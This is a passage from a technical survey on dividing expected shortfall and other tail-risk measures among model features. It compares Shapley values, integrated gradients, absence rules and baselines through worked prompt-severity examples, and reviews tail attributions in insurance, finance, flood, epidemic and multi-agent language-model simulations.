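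Both Shapley methods evaluate about a million coalitions, but Chen's runs the model on all 1,000 prompts for each coalition, while the tail average uses only ten. Sampling 100 random orders of the features instead of evaluating all coalitions reduces the total to about 2 million runs for Chen's method and 21,000 for the tail average. Ordinary SHAP takes more runs than the tail average with a fixed baseline, because it averages over many replacement values for the absent features. With 100 replacements per coalition, the 20,000 runs on the tail become 2 million.

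The low counts for input times gradient and risk impact hold only if the slopes or conditional averages are easy to obtain. An analyst can compute exact slopes from a neural network, but has to estimate them when given only a table of inputs and scores. Tsanakas and Millossovich estimated them by fitting local regressions to 20,000 simulated cases. Very few cases were at the extreme end, where the regression could fail to produce reasonable slopes, so they left out the 30 highest outputs when estimating the gradient.

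## When features interact, does the risk measure still determine the allocation?

The risk measure does not determine the allocation when features interact. ES and a list of axioms can fix the shares for a plain sum, but with interactions the analyst has to make several further choices, each of which can change the shares without changing ES. Example B makes this easy to check, because its ES at the 99.5% level is 52 whatever the analyst chooses.

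### Three divisions of the same 52

| Method | Rude tone | Odd phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley, absent features set to zero | 27 | 25 |
| Shapley, absent features averaged out | 13.6 | 37.1 |
| Path integral, interaction written with the tone squared | 35.3 | 16.7 |

The first row repeats the earlier result, computed from coalition values of 0 with no features, 2 with the tone alone, 0 with the phrasing alone and 52 with both.

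For the second row, we keep the coalition's features in each prompt and average the score over the values that the other features take in the data. If we keep no features, every prompt gets the overall mean of 1.25. If we keep only the tone, rude prompts average $2+50\times0.01=2.5$, so ES is 2.5. If we keep only the phrasing, the ten prompts that contain it average half of 52, so ES is 26. If we keep both, ES is 52, as before.

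| Order | Tone adds | Phrasing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Tone first | 1.25 | 49.5 |
| Phrasing first | 26 | 24.75 |
| Average | 13.625 | 37.125 |

These shares sum to 50.75, which is ES minus the mean. The odd phrasing now has by far the larger share, although the interaction term treats the two features alike. Half of all prompts are rude, so averaging out the tone leaves half of the interaction in place, whereas averaging out the phrasing removes 99% of it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives a simpler case of the same effect. The score is the sum of two independent features, each equal to 1 or 2. When both equal 2, each feature's share is one minus its probability of being 2, so the feature that is less often 2 has the larger share.

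For the third row, replace $50x_1x_2$ with $50x_1^2x_2$. As noted earlier, this leaves the score of every real prompt unchanged but alters the scores along the path. At a fraction $t$ of full strength, the slopes in the five worst prompts are $2+100t^2$ for the tone and $50t^2$ for the phrasing. Integrated from 0 to 1, they give

$$2+\tfrac{100}{3}=35.3\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac{50}{3}=16.7 .$$

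*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the general rule that integrated gradients divides a product of powers of the inputs, each measured from its baseline, in proportion to the exponents. Here the tone's exponent is 2 out of a total of 3, so it gets two thirds of the 50. With an exponent of 100 it would get 49.5. The Shapley shares remain 27 and 25 in every version, because they use only the scores at full strength and at zero.

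### What replaces an absent feature

A fixed absence rule needs a baseline, and zero is only one option. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) shows that the attributions depend on this choice, using the product $x_1x_2$ with both features equal to 1. Integrated gradients give each feature ½ from the baseline (0, 0), but they give the first feature 0 and the second 1 from (1, 0), because only the second feature differs from that baseline.

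The same thing happens to ES in Example B. If the baseline is a rude prompt with ordinary phrasing, the Shapley shares are 0 for the tone and 50 for the phrasing, which sum to ES minus the baseline's score of 2. If the baseline is a polite prompt with odd phrasing, the shares are 52 for the tone and 0 for the phrasing. So either feature can receive the whole difference between ES and the baseline's score, depending on the baseline.

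Averaging over the absent features also requires choosing where to draw their values from. The marginal rule draws them from the whole data set, while the conditional rule draws them only from prompts that have the same values for the present features. Sundararajan and Najmi prove that the two rules give the same result when the features are independent, as they are in Example B.

They differ if we add a third feature to Example B, a misspelling that occurs in exactly the ten prompts with the odd phrasing and has no effect on the score.

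| Absence rule | Rude tone | Odd phrasing | Misspelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at zero | 27 | 25 | 0 |
| Marginal | 13.6 | 37.1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 17.75 | 16.5 | 16.5 |

Under the conditional rule, knowing about the misspelling gives the same information as knowing about the phrasing, so whichever of the two is added second contributes nothing. The two split their credit, which leaves the tone with the largest share. Giving the misspelling any credit violates the dummy axiom, because the model ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same failure in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model ignored seven of its ten variables, but all seven still received nonzero conditional shares.

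The marginal rule avoids this by scoring prompts that never occur, such as one with the misspelling but not the phrasing. Its shares can therefore depend on how the model behaves outside the data. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, take two features that record one quantity in different units, so $x_1=2x_2$ always. The models $10x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+19x_2$ give identical predictions on all real data. For a prediction of 21, the marginal shares are 20 and 1 in the first model and 2 and 19 in the second. The conditional rule gives the two features equal shares in both models.

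Conditional averages are also hard to estimate. Suppose no two prompts share a value of any feature, as can happen when all the features are continuous. Each prompt then matches only itself, whichever features are present, so every coalition except the empty one has the full ES as its value. All features receive equal shares, whatever the model does. Smoothing over similar prompts helps, but someone has to decide how similar they must be. Zhao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which less smoothing tends to credit irrelevant features and more smoothing tends to hide relevant ones.

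### Averaging before or after the risk measure

An analyst can average over absent features before or after computing ES. The figures of 13.6 and 37.1 came from averaging each prompt's score first. The alternative is to compute ES with the same replacement in every prompt, repeat this for each replacement, and average the results. In Example B the two procedures agree, because no replacement puts a different group of prompts ahead of the original group.

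The allocations disagree when a replacement changes which prompts are worst. Suppose a model's output has a severity of 50 when the prompt and its attached document are in the same language, and 0 otherwise. Half of the prompts and, independently, 10% of the documents are in French, and the rest are in English. ES over the worst 1% is 50, and the mean severity is 25.

| ES of the coalition | Neither | Prompt language | Document language | Both | Shares |
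|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average first | 25 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 22.5, 2.5 |
| ES first | 25 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 12.5, 12.5 |

If we know only the document's language, the average severity is 25 for every document, so averaging first hides the danger. If we compute ES first, each replacement creates a group of matching pairs that all score 50. For a coherent risk measure, averaging first never gives a coalition a higher value than computing the risk first, because the risk of an average is at most the average of the risks.

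If we instead give each prompt its own random replacement and pool all the scores before computing ES, the pooled scores have the same distribution as the original scores when the features are independent. In Example B, every coalition, including the empty one, then has an ES of 52, so both features receive an allocation of zero.

Hué, Hurlin and colleagues discuss the same choice for measures of predictive accuracy in *Appendices to "Measuring the Driving Forces of Predictive Performance"*. Averaging the predictions first gives shares that explain the improvement over a model that predicts one constant for everyone. They instead apply the accuracy measure first, so their starting point is the accuracy the model would have if its features were unrelated to the outcome. In a simulated regression with an $R^2$ of 0.55, that starting point is −0.48, so the shares of the two features sum to 1.03.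 The shares from any such method are hard to interpret without knowing the starting point.

### Coordinates, groups and the severity scale

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use affine scale invariance as one of their axioms for integrated gradients. Under this axiom, converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit doesn't change the shares. The axiom covers only changes of unit and zero point, so squaring a feature, as above, can change the shares.

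Choosing different features also changes the Shapley shares. An analyst might describe each prompt in Example B by whether its tone is rude and whether it combines that tone with the odd phrasing. The score is then the sum of 2 for the tone and 50 for the combination, and the shares are 2 and 50.

Splitting a feature has a similar effect. Suppose the rude tone consists of an insult and a threat that always occur together, and the score rises only if both are present. With absent features set to zero, the insult and the threat split the 2 between them and the 50 three ways with the odd phrasing. Together they receive 35.3, and the phrasing receives 16.7. The path integral gives the same shares when the tone is squared, because the product of two identical features is a square. If instead the tone is kept whole and the odd phrasing consists of five words that are all necessary, the words together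 receive 41.7 and the tone receives 10.3.

Grouping the values within a feature can also change its SHAP importance. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) sorted people's ages in US census data into buckets before computing SHAP values. In some cases, the importance ranking of age changed by as much as 20 positions.

The severity scale is also a choice. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that explanations of one model can disagree about the most important feature, and even about signs, depending on whether they explain the model's probability, log-odds or final decision. In Example B with absent features set to zero, the tone's share of ES is 52%. The share rises to 64% if severity is the logarithm of one plus the original score, and is exactly 50% if severity is 1 for any original score above 10 and 0 otherwise.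 Neither change affects which five outputs are the worst.

### The tail level

Changing the level changes ES as well, so the proportions are more informative than the amounts.

| Tail | ES | Absent features zero: tone, phrasing | Absent features averaged: tone, phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 50% | 2.5 | 2.25, 0.25 | 1.1, 0.1 |
| Worst 10% | 4.5 | 3.25, 1.25 | 1.1, 2.1 |
| Worst 1% | 27 | 14.5, 12.5 | 1.1, 24.6 |
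| Worst 0.5% | 52 | 27, 25 | 13.6, 37.1 |

With averaging, the tone has the largest share in the widest tail and the phrasing has the largest share in the others. However, the phrasing's share falls from 96% for the worst 1% of outputs (ten outputs) to 73% for the worst 0.5% (five outputs). Ten prompts contain the odd phrasing, and averaging out the tone gives each of them a score of 26. The true ES for the worst ten outputs is 27, so adding the tone last makes little difference. For the worst five, adding it last raises ES from 26 to 52.

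At some levels, the shares also depend on how the analyst selects the tail. The Shapley shares above use a newly selected tail for each coalition, while tail-averaged SHAP uses only the actual worst outputs. Both methods give 13.6 and 37.1 at the 99.5% level. At 99%, tail-averaged SHAP gives 7.4 and 18.4, while the Shapley shares are 1.1 and 24.6. Chen computed ES only for the worst 5% of returns, so we can't tell from those examples how stable the rankings are across levels.

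### When axioms single out one method

The uniqueness results for feature attribution mostly come from economics. *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus* (Friedman and Moulin, 1995) studies how to divide a joint cost among goods demanded in varying amounts. It considers only rules that are additive in the cost function and charge nothing for a good that does not affect the cost. If such a rule also does not depend on the units of measurement and never lowers a good's share when demand for it rises, it belongs to the random-order family, which includes Shapley. If it does not depend on units and charges interchangeable goods the same price per unit, it is the Aumann-Shapley rule. A third pair of axioms gives serial cost sharing, and no such rule can satisfy any other combination of the four extra axioms.

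Sundararajan and Najmi carried two of these results over to models. Both results assume linearity, the dummy axiom, symmetry and affine scale invariance. If demand monotonicity is added, only Shapley with a fixed baseline satisfies the axioms. If proportionality is added instead, only integrated gradients does. Proportionality applies to scores that depend only on the sum of the features. For example, the cube of $x_1+x_2$ at (5, 1), measured from zero, is 216. Integrated gradients divides this total in proportion to the feature values, into 180 and 36, while Shapley gives 170 and 46.

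However, the argument from economics does not carry over directly to models. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that a cost never falls when demand rises and that cost shares are never negative, whereas a model's output can go up or down. They show that the uniqueness claim for integrated gradients is false as stated, along with two similar claims by other researchers. To repair this, they add an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no share be negative if moving any feature from its baseline towards its actual value never lowers the score.

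With this axiom, completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom permit exactly the averages of monotone paths, which are paths on which no feature reverses direction. In Example B with a zero baseline, if the horizontal axis is the strength of the tone and the vertical axis is the strength of the phrasing, the tone's share is 2 plus 50 times the area under the path. The straight line has an area of ½ and gives 27. A path that adds the tone first has an area of 0 and gives 2, and one that adds the phrasing first has an area of 1 and gives 52. Shapley averages these two extremes. Any share for the tone between 2 and 52 therefore satisfies all four axioms.

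Lundstrom and Razaviyayn narrow this to integrated gradients in several ways, for example by adding affine scale invariance and proportionality, but they still doubt that a single best attribution method exists. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), by contrast, treats the usual axioms as too restrictive for explaining models and uses causal knowledge to favour some orders over others. If the tone always came before the phrasing, the shares would be 2 and 50.

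Lundberg and Lee's axioms do not imply symmetry, although the two argued otherwise. Sundararajan and Najmi found a counterexample. For a product of three features, always adding them in one fixed order satisfies the axioms but gives the last feature all the credit. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) includes a restricted form of symmetry and proves that SHAP is unique, but only for a specified absence rule, which is the function that turns a list of present features into a model input.

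### Applying the axioms to ES

These theorems are about dividing a single output, but several of their axioms also make sense for the ES of many outputs. With a fixed baseline, the shares can still sum to the difference from the baseline, be zero for unused features and stay the same when units change. Non-decreasing positivity also holds for Shapley shares. If setting a feature to its baseline never raises any score, it can't raise ES either, so the feature's share is not negative. The standard deviation lacks this property because a feature that raises only the lowest scores reduces it.

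Linearity fails for ES, as Example A showed. The characterisations by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn all assume linearity, as do the results of Friedman and Moulin and of Sundararajan and Najmi, so none of them applies directly to ES.

One of Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's characterisations also needs symmetric monotonicity, which compares different features across different models. Chen shows that no risk attribution can combine this axiom with completeness and the dummy axiom. In Example A, each part enters the total with a slope of 1, just as it would in a model that contained nothing else, so symmetric monotonicity would make the two shares equal to the stand-alone ESs of 2 and 50. These sum to 52 rather than the 51 that completeness requires.

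An analyst can recover uniqueness in two ways. The first is to apply the axioms to each output separately and then average the resulting shares over the tail. This gives one allocation for each set of axioms and baseline, unless outputs tie at the edge of the tail. The second is to fix the coalition values first and then use Young's theorem, which does not need linearity. The theorem applies here because, when features interact, a prompt's score can be any function of the features present, so any set of coalition values can occur even with a single test prompt. Both methods give a unique allocation only after the analyst has made the choices above, and the two allocations can differ, as they do for the worst 1% of Example B.

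### Does each choice answer its own question?

The usual defence of the rival allocations is that they are answers to different questions, so they don't contradict each other. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) make this argument for the marginal and conditional rules in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* and test it on two problems. In one, a model predicts whether borrowers will default. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set the top ones to their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much more with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. This makes sense because changing a feature the model doesn't use can't change its prediction.

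The other problem uses real gene activity from leukaemia patients. The researchers simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a sparse linear model to it. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal ranking, because a sparse model tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. When the researchers fitted a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes, the marginal ranking improved too. The choice of model can therefore partly substitute for the choice of absence rule.

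The same defense applies to baselines. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest explaining a loan refusal by comparing the applicant with one who has the same age and other unchangeable features, so that only changeable features receive shares. In Example B, the shares of 0 and 50 describe what the odd phrasing adds to prompts that are already rude. A developer who cannot control whether users are rude may find those shares more useful than 27 and 25.

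The defence works less well for the path. No prompt that a user could type would distinguish $x_1x_2$ from $x_1^2x_2$, so 27 and 35.3 come from different assumptions about half-rude prompts, rather than from different questions about prompts a user could type. Grouping is an intermediate case, because a developer who can filter out only whole phrases has a reason to treat phrases as features, but often the boundaries just reflect how someone happened to divide the text.

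### What makes an allocation reproducible

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for explanations of single predictions. It covers the model and the number being explained, the features and their grouping, the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, the path or sampling method, the axioms satisfied, the approximation error, sanity checks, tests of accuracy or stability, and known failure modes. When two methods disagree, Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that both explain the same number with the same features and baseline, and then measuring the approximation error. They consider only the remaining disagreement substantive.

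An allocation of tail risk needs more detail than this. Someone who wants to reproduce it also has to know:

- which prompts the scores come from and how they are weighted
- the severity scale, the risk measure, the tail level and the treatment of ties
- whether averaging over absent features comes before or after the risk measure
- whether each coalition has its own tail or all use the tail of the full model
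- the total being divided, including the value with no features present.

Anyone with the prompts can reproduce the first allocation of Example B, 27 for rude tone and 25 for odd phrasing, from the following description. The risk measure is ES over the worst 0.5% of 1,000 equally weighted prompts, scored by $2x_1+50x_1x_2$, where $x_1$ is rude tone and $x_2$ is odd phrasing, each 0 or 1. Absent features are set to 0, and the tail is selected again for each coalition. The shares are exact Shapley values, averaged over both orders. ES is 52 with both features and 0 with neither, and there are no ties at the edge of the tail.

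## What have tail attributions shown on fitted models?

An analyst who already has average attributions will want to know whether tail attributions rank the features differently. A clean test would change only the risk measure and keep the model, the data and the attribution rule fixed. Most of the experiments below also change something else, so it is harder to tell why two rankings differ.

### A neural network for bike rentals

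In *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles*, Merz, Richman and colleagues (2021) studied a network that predicts what share of bike rentals in Washington, D.C., comes from casual rather than registered users. The data cover 17,379 hours in 2011 and 2012, and the casual share averages 17%. The network has three hidden layers of 20, 15 and 10 neurons and uses 11 features, including the hour, the month, the temperature and whether it is a working day.

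Merz and colleagues average input times gradient over all the hours whose predictions lie at a given quantile, which gives the sensitivity of VaR at that level. Averaging this sensitivity over all levels above 99% would give the sensitivity of ES. Since few hours have exactly the same prediction, they smooth over neighbouring levels, so their figure for the 99% level also includes hours with lower predictions.

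As Example B showed, input times gradient can count an interaction twice. Merz and colleagues correct for this with second-order terms. Let $a$ be a reference point, $g_j$ the slope of the model in feature $j$, and $g_{jk}$ the rate at which that slope changes with feature $k$. Then

$$g(x)\approx g(a)+\sum_j (x_j-a_j)\,g_j(x)-\tfrac12\sum_{j,k}(x_j-a_j)(x_k-a_k)\,g_{jk}(x).$$

In Example B, with zero as the reference point, the slopes contribute 52 for the rude tone and 50 for the odd phrasing, and the second-order term subtracts 50, leaving the correct total of 52. Merz and colleagues split each interaction term equally between its two features, which gives 27 to the rude tone and 25 to the odd phrasing, the same as the Shapley shares with absent features set to zero. The correction is exact for a product of two features but fails for a product of three. The slopes count such a product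 three times and the second-order terms subtract it three times, so it disappears from the total.

The accuracy of the approximation therefore depends on the reference point, which should lie near the middle of the data. Merz and colleagues used gradient descent to find the point that gave the best fit across 99 levels, from 1% to 99%. The search may stop at a local optimum, and a single reference point can suit the middle of the distribution better than the tail. They suggest that an analyst interested in, say, the levels from 95% to 99% could choose a separate point for them, but the attributions would not be comparable with those at other levels.

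With the chosen point, the second-order sums closely followed the network's actual quantiles. Interaction terms made up a substantial part of these sums, and the largest were between working day and hour, working day and month, and hour and month.

Merz and colleagues compared the results with permutation importance, which shuffles one feature at a time and measures how much worse the predictions become. By that measure, hour, working day and temperature were by far the most important features. The quantile attributions also showed month to be important, and they changed with the level of the prediction. Temperature, month and working day explained most of the prediction at the 20% level, and hour became important at the 60% level. These rankings leave out interactions, which matter mostly at low levels and change the importance of hour at the 20% level.

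The ranking therefore depended on the output level, but its difference from permutation importance has two other explanations. Permutation importance measures a feature's effect on accuracy, not on the size of the prediction, and it ignores correlations between features. Month and temperature are highly correlated, so shuffling the month leaves much of its information available through temperature. The feature rankings also cover only the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% levels, none of which is as extreme as the worst 1%.

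Networks fitted to the same data can differ, so Merz and colleagues repeated the analysis on four of them. The best reference point changed, but the sums of the first-order, second-order and interaction terms had similar shapes, and Merz and colleagues judged the attributions rather robust. These sums are totals over all features, so two features could exchange attributions from one network to the next without changing them.

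### A simulated insurer

Tsanakas and Millossovich tested their sensitivities on the insurer described earlier. Claims in line 1 average 153 with a standard deviation of 44, and claims in line 2 average 200 with a standard deviation of 10. The reinsurer pays the part of the total between 380 and 410.

Tsanakas and Millossovich compared ES at two levels with two exponential distortions, which give some weight to every quantile but more to the worse ones. The table shows each sensitivity as a fraction of the risk measure.

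| Input | ES at 99% | ES at 95% | Steep exponential | Mild exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 0.593 | 0.567 | 0.550 | 0.425 |
| Line 2 | 0.415 | 0.454 | 0.460 | 0.416 |
| Inflation | 1.001 | 1.019 | 1.009 | 0.834 |
| Reinsurer's default | 0.050 | 0.043 | 0.038 | 0.019 |

All four measures rank the inputs in the same order, although the gap between the two lines almost disappears under the mild exponential. The table has no column for the mean, but its ranking can be inferred from the model's inputs. Without reinsurance, the sensitivity of the mean to each line is proportional to that line's average claims, so line 2 comes first. The reinsurer's payments lower both sensitivities, but not by enough to change the order. Line 1 still matters more for the tail because it produces the unusually large claims.

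In the same model, Tsanakas and Millossovich treated the reinsurance deductible of 380 as an input. Its sensitivity was 0.182 under the mild exponential and zero under both versions of ES, because in the worst cases the reinsurer has already paid its maximum and a slightly different deductible does not change the loss. They take this as a reason to prefer a measure that covers the whole distribution, but zero is the right answer for someone who only wants to explain the worst outcomes.

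In another example, the insurer also holds investments, and a common factor makes large claims coincide with poor investment returns. At high loss levels, the sensitivity to the common factor was far larger than those to the two separate factors, which approached zero. Tsanakas and Millossovich had built strong dependence between extreme losses into the simulation, so here the method recovered a known property of the tail.

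### Stocks and factor models

Chen computed Shapley shares of ES over the worst 5% of daily returns, first for a portfolio of Microsoft, Pfizer, Tesla, JP Morgan and Netflix stock with weights chosen to minimise ES in 2023. The portfolio's ES was 0.019, compared with about 0.033 for the weighted sum of the individual stocks' ES. Microsoft had the largest weight, at 42%, and the largest reduction from its stand-alone risk.

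In a portfolio that minimises ES, moving a little money from one stock to another cannot reduce ES. ES must therefore have the same slope with respect to the weight of every stock held, unless ties create a kink. Each stock's Euler share then equals its portfolio weight, so the shares add no information beyond the weights.

The second example comes closer to explaining a fitted model. Chen trained small neural networks, with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, to predict the daily returns of Tesla and Google from the returns of 12 industries. The residual counted as a thirteenth feature. For Tesla in 2023, consumer durables had the largest share of expected shortfall among the industries, followed by manufacturing, technology and finance. For Google, the residual had the largest share of all 13 features.

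Chen checked these results against what one would expect of the two companies. Google's large residual is consistent with its fall of more than 9% in October 2023 after disappointing cloud earnings. But the worst 5% of a trading year is only 12 or 13 days, and that one day adds about 0.7 percentage points to their average loss, so the ranking may reflect one event more than a lasting property of the stock. Chen did not compute mean attributions for these networks, so the example cannot show whether the tail ranking differs from the average one. In the third example, an option on the S&P 500, Chen allocated a standard deviation, so it doesn't test a tail measure.

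### Which features decide whether a failure happens?

Engineers often define a threshold for failure, such as the height of a dyke, and ask which inputs determine whether the output exceeds it. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) introduced target Shapley effects for this question in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*. The method replaces the output with an indicator that equals 1 if the system fails and 0 otherwise, then divides the indicator's variance among the inputs. A coalition's value is the variance of the failure probability conditional on its inputs, divided by the indicator's variance. The inputs' shares are never negative and sum to 100%.

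If we define failure in Example B as a severity above 10, the target Shapley effects are 25% for the rude tone and 75% for the odd phrasing. These are close to the ES shares with absent features averaged out, which were 27% and 73%. But target Shapley effects don't depend on how severe a failure is, so they would stay the same if the interaction added 5,000 instead of 50.

Il Idrissi and colleagues applied the method to a simplified river model with six inputs, in which the water has a 0.45% probability of rising above a 54.5-metre dyke. The flow rate had a share of 24.3%, the friction of the riverbed 22.6% and the downstream level 16.7%. Earlier work had found that the flow rate and the downstream level had the most influence on the water level. Friction therefore ranked higher for floods than for the water level, although the earlier work also used a different method.

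The other three inputs received about 12% each, which is hard to believe for the length of the river stretch. That length varies by at most 10 metres in 5,000, which changes the water level by only two or three millimetres according to the model's formula. Such a small change can rarely decide whether the dyke holds. Il Idrissi and colleagues attribute the sizeable shares of the minor inputs to interactions. The estimation method is probably also responsible, because it treats the most similar cases in the sample as if their inputs matched exactly. Repeating the estimate 300 times gave similar results, but this doesn't rule out a bias that affects every repetition.

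Their second application is one of the few direct comparisons of ordinary and tail attributions on the same model. The model simulates the first wave of COVID-19 in France and predicts the peak number of patients in intensive care. After calibration to real data, eight uncertain inputs remained. The ordinary Shapley effects divide the variance of the peak among these inputs, while the target effects divide the variance of an indicator of whether the peak exceeded 6,300 beds, as it did in 10.9% of 5,000 runs.

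The recovery time of patients with few or no symptoms ranked first under both, but its share fell from about 35% to 22%. The date of the lockdown rose to about 15%. The recovery time of patients with symptoms overtook the virus's basic reproduction number. Three minor inputs rose from about 5% each to just under 10%. The tail ranking therefore differed in the middle but not at the top, and most of the large changes moved the shares closer to an equal split of 12.5%.

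This levelling is clearer in an earlier version of the model, which had 20 inputs. Il Idrissi and colleagues raised the threshold in steps from 5,000 to 200,000 beds, which reduced the proportion of failures from 58.1% to 2.2%. At low thresholds, the lockdown date accounted for more than half of the total. As failures became rarer, its share fell and every input's share approached 5%.

Much of this follows from the mathematics of the indicator. A coalition's value equals the correlation between the failures of two runs that share the coalition's inputs and draw all the others independently. If the output is a weighted sum of independent normal inputs, that correlation approaches zero as the threshold rises, unless the runs share every input. In the limit, only the last input to join adds any value, and each input is last equally often, so all inputs get equal shares. For weights of 1, 6 and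 4, the Euler shares of ES are 2%, 68% and 30% at every tail level, while the target Shapley effects slowly approach a third each. Near-equal target effects for a rare failure are therefore not evidence that the inputs contribute equally to its severity.

Because the coalition values use conditional averages, an input that the model ignores can again receive a share. In a test by Il Idrissi and colleagues, the model was a simple sum of the other inputs, and the ignored input's share rose as its correlation with one of them increased. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Demange-Chryst, Bachoc and Morio, 2022) focuses on how much computation the method needs and proposes estimators that deliberately sample more failures.

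### Effects on a quantile

Quantile-oriented indices measure how much uncertainty about a feature contributes to the spread of the output around a chosen quantile. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps (2021), in *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis*, use a loss that penalises errors above and below the quantile differently. For an output $X$ and a guess $\theta$, it is

$$\psi_\alpha(X,\theta)=(X-\theta)\big(\alpha-\mathbf 1\{X\le\theta\}\big).$$

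The average loss is smallest when $\theta$ is the $\alpha$-quantile. A feature's index is the fraction by which this minimum loss falls, on average, when $\theta$ can depend on the feature's value. The same definition with squared error in place of $\psi_\alpha$ gives the usual share of variance explained by the feature.

Despite the name, the total is closely related to ES. Writing out the smallest average loss gives

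$$\min_\theta E[\psi_\alpha(X,\theta)]=(1-\alpha)\big(\mathrm{ES}_\alpha(X)-E[X]\big).$$

The index is therefore the fraction of the gap between ES and the mean that knowing the feature removes on average. Elie-Dit-Cosaque and Maume-Deschamps also propose a Shapley version, because the plain indices are hard to interpret when features depend on each other. If each set's index is its coalition value and the features are independent, this version gives the same proportions as computing ES first and then averaging over the absent features.

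Their simplest test has an exact answer. The output is $X_1-X_2$, where the inputs are independent and follow the same exponential distribution, which has a long tail of high values. Each input accounts for half of the variance, but the first has more influence on quantiles above the median, and the second has more on those below. At the 99% level, the formula above gives indices of 0.80 for the first input and 0.06 for the second. High outputs come mainly from unusually high values of the first input, since the second cannot fall below zero.

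### Changing how often a feature occurs

The sensitivities of Tsanakas and Millossovich change the values of an input. Score-based sensitivities instead change its probability distribution. In this context, "score" is a statistical term for the slope of the log-probability $\log p_\theta(x)$ with respect to a parameter $\theta$, and has nothing to do with severity. For a failure event $F$,

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}P(F)=E\Big[\mathbf 1_F\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p_\theta(x)\Big].$$

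The formula doesn't require a smooth model or new model runs, because the analyst only reweights the failures already in the sample. It does require a known distribution for the inputs. The method gives the effect of making a feature slightly more common, which is often more relevant to prompts than the effect of making a feature stronger. It doesn't divide a total among the features.

In Example A, where failure again means a severity above 10, making the odd phrasing 10% more common raises the failure probability by 10%, while making the rude tone more common has no effect on it. The rude tone has the larger effect on mean severity, which rises by 0.1 with 10% more rude prompts and by 0.05 with 10% more odd phrasings. In Example B, making either feature 10% more common raises the failure probability by 10%. Like input times gradient, the method counts an interaction in full for each feature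 involved.

### Extreme events among language model agents

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) applied Shapley values to simulations in which language models act as workers, investors or social network users. They measured risk by the volatility of inflation, the volatility of a stock index and the spread of the agents' beliefs. A run counted as extreme once its risk exceeded a threshold chosen by experts. They analysed five extreme runs for each of the three simulations and five language models.

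The features here are the agents' individual actions, such as selling shares at a certain step. If a coalition lacks an action, Tang and colleagues replace it with one that experts have marked as safe and run the simulation again. Each action's share is therefore its contribution to the risk of one run, not to an ES over many runs. They estimated the shares by sampling. In small cases with four agents and five steps, where they could also compute exact values, estimates from 1,000 samples matched them almost perfectly.

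The test of the attributions was to replace the three or ten actions with the highest shares and measure how much the risk fell. The baselines were random scores, two methods that ask a language model for the answer, and a method based on counterfactual changes. Shapley gave the largest reduction in 24 of 30 comparisons. In the stock market run by GPT-4o mini, replacing ten actions reduced the risk by 60%, compared with 22% for the next best method.

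Replacing the top actions did not always reduce the risk by much, and in the economy run by Qwen-Plus, replacing the top three increased it by 32%. Every other method did worse. A Shapley share averages an action's effect over many coalitions, while this test replaces only a few actions in the complete run, so the two can disagree when actions interact. The test also uses the same safe actions and risk measure as the attribution, which gives Shapley an advantage over methods that don't use them.

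Tang and colleagues conclude that a small group of agents usually drives an extreme event. Their evidence is the Gini coefficient of the agents' contributions, which is 0 if all contributions are equally large and approaches 1 if one agent accounts for everything. Random contributions from a normal distribution centred on zero would give about 0.37 for ten agents and 0.39 for twenty. The average coefficients for the ten-agent economy, 0.46 to 0.61, are clearly higher than this, but those for the twenty-agent social network, 0.33 to 0.40, are not.

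The claim that agents tend to raise or lower the risk together has a similar problem. In the stock market, measured synchrony was between 0.25 and 0.35, and independent random contributions from ten agents would give about 0.32. The timing results are more distinctive. In the economy, most of the risk had usually built up long before the event, while in the social network it formed just before it. Tang and colleagues analysed only extreme runs, so they could not test whether ordinary runs have the same patterns.

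### Missing tests

None of these experiments allocates the ES of severity scores given to a language model's answers. Tang and colleagues use language models, but they attribute risk to actions in a simulation, not to features of a prompt. The other fitted models have between 8 and 20 named inputs, whereas a prompt has no fixed list of features.

None of the experiments on real data has a known correct allocation either. Knowing the model's formula isn't enough, because the shares still depend on the absence rule and the other choices discussed earlier. A researcher could get around this by planting one feature that adds a little harm to many outputs and another that adds a lot of harm to a few, as in Example A. The researcher could then fit a model to the data, apply the same attribution rule to both the mean and ES, and check whether each ranking recovers the planted effects.

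## How many samples does an allocation of rare outputs need?

In a sample of 10,000 outputs, only ten belong to the tail at the 99.9% level. Each Euler share of ES is an average over those ten, and the other 9,990 outputs only help to identify them. Even a large sample can therefore give a very rough allocation.

### The error of an ES share

Let $N$ be the number of outputs and $k=N(1-\alpha)$ the number in the tail. With $X_{i,j}$ for the amount that feature $i$ adds to output $j$, the estimated share is

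$$\hat a_i=\frac1k\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{worst }k}X_{i,j} .$$

When the scores spread out smoothly and the sample is large, its standard error is approximately

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat a_i)\approx\sqrt{\frac{s_i^2+\alpha\,(a_i-m_i)^2}{k}} .$$

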